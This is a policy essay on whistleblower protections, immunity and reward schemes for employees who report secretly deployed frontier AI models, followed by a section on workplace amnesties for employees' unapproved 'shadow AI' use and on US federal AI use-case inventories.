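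Even the federal bill leaves a gap that matters for hidden deployments. It covers reports of security lapses, violations of law and failures to respond to a danger. If a developer secretly runs a very powerful model but breaks no law and takes what its staff consider sensible precautions, an employee who thinks the government should know about the model has nothing to report that the bill covers. A duty to declare such models would close this gap.

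### The warnings of 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within days, US senators called for AI rules (Business Standard, 2026, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*).

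David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach guaranteed periodic failures, which were growing as its systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no known connection to Robinson's departure.

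Coxon and Robinson drew attention to AI's risks, but mostly by giving their judgment of the companies. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but worried that competition would later push it to. Anthropic's apparent tolerance of Hubinger's reply is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the company would treat an employee who revealed a secret model.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects employees who warn the public. International best practice protects them when the danger is urgent or grave, or when nobody has acted on persistent wrongdoing, but Ganz and Koch don't recommend this for the United States because such protection has no precedent there. Employees who want to inform the public therefore have a reason to speak to journalists anonymously, as more than two dozen people did with Axios in November.

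### Protection, immunity and reward

A government can offer an employee three different things, and people often confuse them:

| Offer | What it does | What it leaves the employee facing |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Forbids the employer to punish the employee for reporting | Prosecution for their own part |
| Immunity | Stops the government from punishing the employee for their own part | Dismissal and lost equity |
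| Reward | Pays the employee for useful information | Both, unless another rule helps |

Bradley Birkenfeld, the UBS whistleblower, received a reward but not immunity. He had taken part in the scheme he exposed, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to 40 months in prison. In 2012, shortly after his release, the IRS paid him $104 million.

The federal AI bill protects employees only from retaliation, and only for "any lawful act" in making a report. An employee who broke into a colleague's account to gather evidence might lose that protection. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for the disclosure itself. This would help an employee sued by their employer over a confidentiality agreement, but it would not excuse them for helping to cause the problem they reported.

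Few AI employees seem to need the wider kind of immunity today, because SB 53 fines the developer, not individual employees. More would need it if a law made individuals responsible for the accuracy of a declaration, since the people who helped prepare a false one would have the best evidence but also the greatest legal risk. An AI law could give immunity to engineers who report on their own, much as cartel leniency protects employees who cooperate, while excluding the executive who ordered the deception.

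### What the SEC's rewards have achieved

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known reward programme. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis. Someone who voluntarily provides original information that leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. The average was about $5 million, but one award of $279 million made up roughly an eighth of the total. In the 2024 financial year the SEC awarded $255 million to 47 people and received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two individuals. Awards usually concern tips from earlier years, so dividing recipients by tips does not give an exact success rate, but most people who send a tip clearly get nothing.

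These totals also don't show how many violations would have stayed hidden without the rewards. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of cases in health care and 14% elsewhere. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, but the industry may differ in other ways too. British financial regulators looked at the American schemes in 2014 and found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures.

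Critics also worry that employees will bypass their company's own compliance staff, or let a violation grow because a bigger penalty means a bigger reward. The SEC's rules are meant to prevent both. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as made on the date of the internal one. The SEC can also reduce an award for unreasonable delay. It can pay people who took part in a violation, unless they were convicted of a related crime, but it does not promise participants immunity.

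A similar programme for AI would need larger fines than California's. Even a 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, little more than half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. With the $50 million fine in the hypothetical declaration scheme above, the reward would be between $5 million and $15 million. If reporting carries an even chance of losing two years' pay, the engineer's expected loss is $557,000. A one in ten chance of a $5 million reward is worth $500,000, which almost offsets that loss. Protection that slightly reduced the risk of dismissal would cover the difference.

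An employee may already qualify for an SEC reward for reporting that an AI company misled its investors, for example about what its internal models have done. An employee who reports a danger that the company never misled investors about would probably get no reward.

### How a likely report changes the company's choice

In the previous section's example, a developer with an alarming model expected to lose $84 million by declaring it and $42 million by staying silent with a 20% chance of discovery. Suppose 50 employees know about the model, each may independently report it, and a report costs the company as much as any other discovery.

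| Chance that each employee reports | Overall chance of discovery | Average cost of declaring | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | $84 million | $42 million |
| 0.5% | 38% | $101 million | $79 million |
| 1.25% | 57% | $119 million | $120 million |
| 2% | 71% | $132 million | $149 million |

The developer declares the model once each employee has about a one in 80 chance of reporting it. This works even if no employee reports anything, as long as the company believes one of them might.

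This probably overstates the effect, because colleagues influence one another. If all 50 would either report or keep quiet together, a 1.25% chance of a report raises the overall chance of discovery only from 20% to 21%. The company can also reduce the risk of discovery by telling fewer people. If only ten know, even a 2% chance that each reports makes discovery only about 35% likely, and the company stays silent. But an internal model is more valuable when many people use it, so the pressure to disclose should be greatest for models in wide use, as Mythos was at Anthropic before its release.

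According to figures that Ganz and Koch cite, whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. If these are shares of detected fraud, they leave out fraud that stayed hidden. They still suggest that employees are more likely than internal auditors to expose what a company is hiding.

### Leaks, false reports and guarded conversations

A report about a dangerous model may contain information that a foreign spy or a competitor wants. SB 53 and the federal bill limit this risk by protecting reports to officials but not to the press. However, the federal bill would let an employee report to any member of Congress, and not every congressional office can keep such material secure. A secure channel to an agency with technical staff would be better, and Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving these reports have confidentiality systems and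 access to AI expertise. Before disclosing anything, employees can use a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, to question independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. The federal bill could also improve security, since it protects employees who report that their company's models would be easy to steal.

False reports are a real burden, as the SEC found when two people sent it more than 14,000 tips. Ganz and Koch would protect employees whose belief was reasonable for someone with their expertise, even if it turns out to be wrong, but not people who invent a danger. Rewards give people little reason to file false reports if the government pays only when a report leads to a penalty, although investigators still have to read the bad ones.

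The objection about candour seems harder to answer. If managers fear that any message could end up with a regulator, they may stop writing down their concerns or exclude safety staff from meetings. That would make the company less safe and leave less evidence for investigators. One reply is to make internal reporting work well enough that few employees need to report outside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal process for covered employees, with monthly updates on what the company has done about each report. Protection should also extend to researchers whose job is to find problems, because otherwise an employer can argue that they were only doing their job. California's general law already protects them.

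Good internal channels could also leave the government knowing less, because an employee who gets a satisfactory answer has no reason to contact a regulator. A state could learn about those cases by requiring developers to list serious internal complaints, without names, in the summaries they already file.

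## Workplace amnesties for unapproved use of AI

Staff at ordinary companies and public bodies often hide their AI use from their employers. An accountant may paste a client's figures into a free chatbot, or a programmer may run an AI agent on a work laptop without asking. Such use is usually called "shadow AI", and some writers on technology and compliance recommend that employers offer an amnesty for it.

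### How many employees hide it

The best figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

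Among surveyed employees who used AI, 44% had used it at work in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it. Both figures include people who answered "rarely"; without them, the figures are 31% and 42%. Nearly half had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers suspect people still understated their misuse.

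More recent figures come mostly from companies with products to sell. In a PagerDuty survey, 66% of office professionals had done work with AI tools they thought their employer did not permit, according to TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI*. A May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees found that 76% used tools they had found themselves, while only 21% had clear guidelines for their own role (HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*).

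Managers sometimes know about unapproved AI use. In a 2025 Cybernews survey of 1,003 employed Americans, reported by MarketingProfs, 59% used unapproved tools, but 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use them, so in many companies the people who would run an amnesty may need it themselves.

### Why they hide it

Fear of discipline is only one reason workers hide their use of AI. In EMARKETER's *AI at work*, 30% of workers who keep their AI use secret thought their bosses would respond to the time saved by giving them more work, another 30% feared job cuts, and 29% worried that their skills would seem less valuable. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Deloitte also found many workers are secretive because they worry managers will think AI can do their jobs.

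Some people hide their AI use because they are embarrassed. One worker interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) avoided mentioning AI to older colleagues because it was "best not to agitate them". A data analyst interviewed for the same paper had assumed that only junior staff used it and was surprised to learn that his boss did too.

Other workers don't see themselves as hiding anything. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that the most common practice among freelancers was to disclose AI use only when a client asked. Nearly two-thirds believed clients could usually spot it anyway. Clients were much less confident they could, and generally wanted freelancers to tell them first.

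### What disclosure does to trust

Some evidence supports workers who expect colleagues to think less of them for disclosing AI use. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In each experiment, participants had less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI.

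Trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers (Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory (obhdp (2025), in *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*), so an employer can't prevent the loss of trust just by requiring everyone to disclose.

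But trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. That gives a worker who expects to be exposed a reason to come forward first.

The penalty for using AI may depend on where people work. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The difference was 0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had.

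Butler and colleagues then asked 447 Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom used AI to write code, to review four pieces of code. They randomly varied whether the author appeared to have used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed, but a junior title lowered the ratings. Some engineers may have missed the AI label, which appeared in a short message beside the code, so the true penalty could be somewhat larger than measured. Schilke and Reimann also found that a positive view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly. Still, the penalty probably shrinks where almost everyone uses AI and knows that their colleagues do.

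Reassurance from an employer may not be enough. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told some of them that the evaluator would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. When the evaluator could see this, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they all knew that the evaluator had been told to judge expected accuracy. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew their good track record did not help.

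The workers' fears were reasonable. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, the raters marked workers down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer, even though the raters' own pay depended on picking accurate workers.

### How an amnesty would run

In an AI amnesty as TechTarget describes it, employees say what tools they use, for what purposes and with what kinds of business data. Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* recommends holding one before any enforcement begins. For the accountant with the free chatbot, it might go like this:

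1. The employer announces a 30-day window and promises not to discipline anyone for past use that they declare, with exceptions for conduct such as stealing data.
2. The accountant lists the chatbot, the tasks and the client data involved.
3. The employer works out what data has left the company. The accountant's personal account may still hold the clients' figures, and would go on holding them if the accountant changed jobs, so someone has to make sure they are deleted.
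4. The employer approves the chatbot, replaces it with one it controls, or bans it.
5. When the window closes, normal discipline applies to anything that staff have not declared.

The accountant could instead ask for an approved chatbot and never mention the old one, much as many Americans began reporting offshore accounts without admitting to past evasion. The employer would then have an accurate list of tools but would not know about the clients' data.

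No named employer seems to have published the results of an AI amnesty, so it is unclear how many tools an amnesty uncovers or whether staff stop hiding new ones. Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* argues that unapproved tools are useful market research because they show what staff need. The argument is plausible, but it is not a finding. An employer could test an amnesty fairly cheaply by holding it in half its departments first and comparing what staff declare with its network records.

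The decision in the fourth step may matter as much as the promise in the first. Suppose the lost standing from admitting to AI use is as bad for an employee as losing 2 weeks' pay. Getting caught is as bad as losing 8 weeks' pay, 3 for lost standing and 5 for discipline. Having the tool for the coming year is worth 10 weeks' pay, and the employee loses the tool only if the employer bans it and knows about the use.

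| What the employer does | Cost of admitting | Cost of getting caught | Chance of getting caught at which the employee admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers no amnesty and bans the tool | 17 | 18 | 94% |
| Waives discipline but bans the tool | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Waives discipline and approves the tool for everyone | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Does the same and keeps the employee's name from their manager, which halves the lost standing | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |

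Waiving discipline will bring few staff forward if they expect the employer to ban whatever they declare. The employer could promise at the start that anyone who loses a tool will get an approved substitute within a few weeks. It could also publish how many people came forward, without naming them. A worker who learns that half the department uses AI has less reason to be embarrassed, and colleagues may have less reason to disapprove.

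The chance of getting caught depends on the device. Employers can search their own computers, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) introduces an openly available detector for unapproved AI agents on company machines. A chatbot on an employee's own phone is much harder to find, and TechRadar reports that employees sometimes use personal devices to hide their AI use.

Some employers prefer a ban. Samsung imposed one in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*. In the Melbourne survey, 67% of employees whose organisation banned generative AI reported breaking rules or uploading sensitive material, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. These figures suggest that many people keep using AI despite a ban, but they can't show that bans cause misuse, since people with no policy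 have fewer rules to break and only 6% of employees reported a ban.

People seem to be more open about using AI when they have clear permission. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers disclosed AI use more readily when client policies encouraged it. But the permission has to be specific. Freelancers considered drafting emails a minor task, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. A list of approved tasks and data would avoid that misunderstanding better than a rule allowing "minor" use.

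### What an employer can and cannot promise

An employer can waive its own penalties for past unapproved AI use that employees declare. It can promise not to fire or demote them for it, mention it in their performance reviews, or pass their names to managers. It should put these promises in writing and say who will read the declarations.

A workplace amnesty cannot waive other people's rights. Hwang and colleagues note that secret AI use can breach privacy rules, client contracts and professional standards. If the accountant's upload broke a confidentiality agreement, the client can still sue the firm, and perhaps the accountant. The employer can offer to pay the accountant's legal costs, but it cannot make the client drop the claim. A professional body or privacy regulator can also act, whatever the employer has promised.

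If an amnesty reveals that personal data has reached an outside company, the employer may have to investigate and notify the people affected. The disclosures also create a written record, which a court might order the employer to hand over. An employer should therefore take legal advice before the amnesty begins, and should not promise complete confidentiality. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* advises employers to make people feel safe to disclose, but an employee who is told "nothing will happen to you" and then gets a letter from a regulator will feel deceived.

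Promises about jobs are the hardest to believe. An employer may sincerely promise not to use the declarations to choose whom to lay off, but once it knows that one person with a chatbot can do the work of two, it cannot forget this when it sets next year's budget. Similarly, after Argentines declared their foreign assets, a later government raised the tax on those assets. A promise covering a fixed period, such as no AI-related job cuts for a year, would be easier for staff to check than a general assurance.

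### Compulsory inventories in government

US law requires federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI "use cases" (particular applications of AI) rather than rely on voluntary disclosure. Agencies must publish the inventory every year, but they may withhold sensitive use cases. Auditors have found that these inventories are often late or incomplete.

GAO's *Uses and Risks for Small Business Contracting and Innovation Research* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirements for these inventories had been developing since 2020. Officials could not explain why there were no earlier inventories, because the agency had kept few records and the responsible staff had changed.

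The IRS did better, but its inventory still had gaps. In June 2025 it had 126 use cases, up from 10 in 2022. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) identified problems with 62 entries, and more than a quarter of all use cases had no expected benefit listed. The IRS also added some use cases late. It began work in November 2022 on a tool to spot possible insider threats among users of its systems, but did not list it until June 2025.

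The IRS had also entirely left out several AI tools that its criminal investigators used to gather online information, as well as AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials responsible for the missing tools knew that the IRS had rules on AI but not that the rules covered contractors' systems. Officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI at all.

Fear of punishment does not seem to have caused these omissions, so an amnesty would have done little to prevent them. The IRS mostly needed clearer instructions and someone to read its contracts, thousands of which it had not examined. It had also suspended its quality checks after losing staff. Confidentiality might have helped in one case, since the criminal investigators said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested that they describe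 these tools briefly in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate one.

An inventory of this kind can also miss what an amnesty is designed to find. At the IRS, a use case generally starts when a manager formally approves resources for it. An employee's quiet use of a free chatbot has no such approval, so nobody would think to list it. An amnesty, however, can reveal only the AI that staff know they are using. To find AI features that a supplier has added to software approved years ago, the employer will have to ask the supplier.
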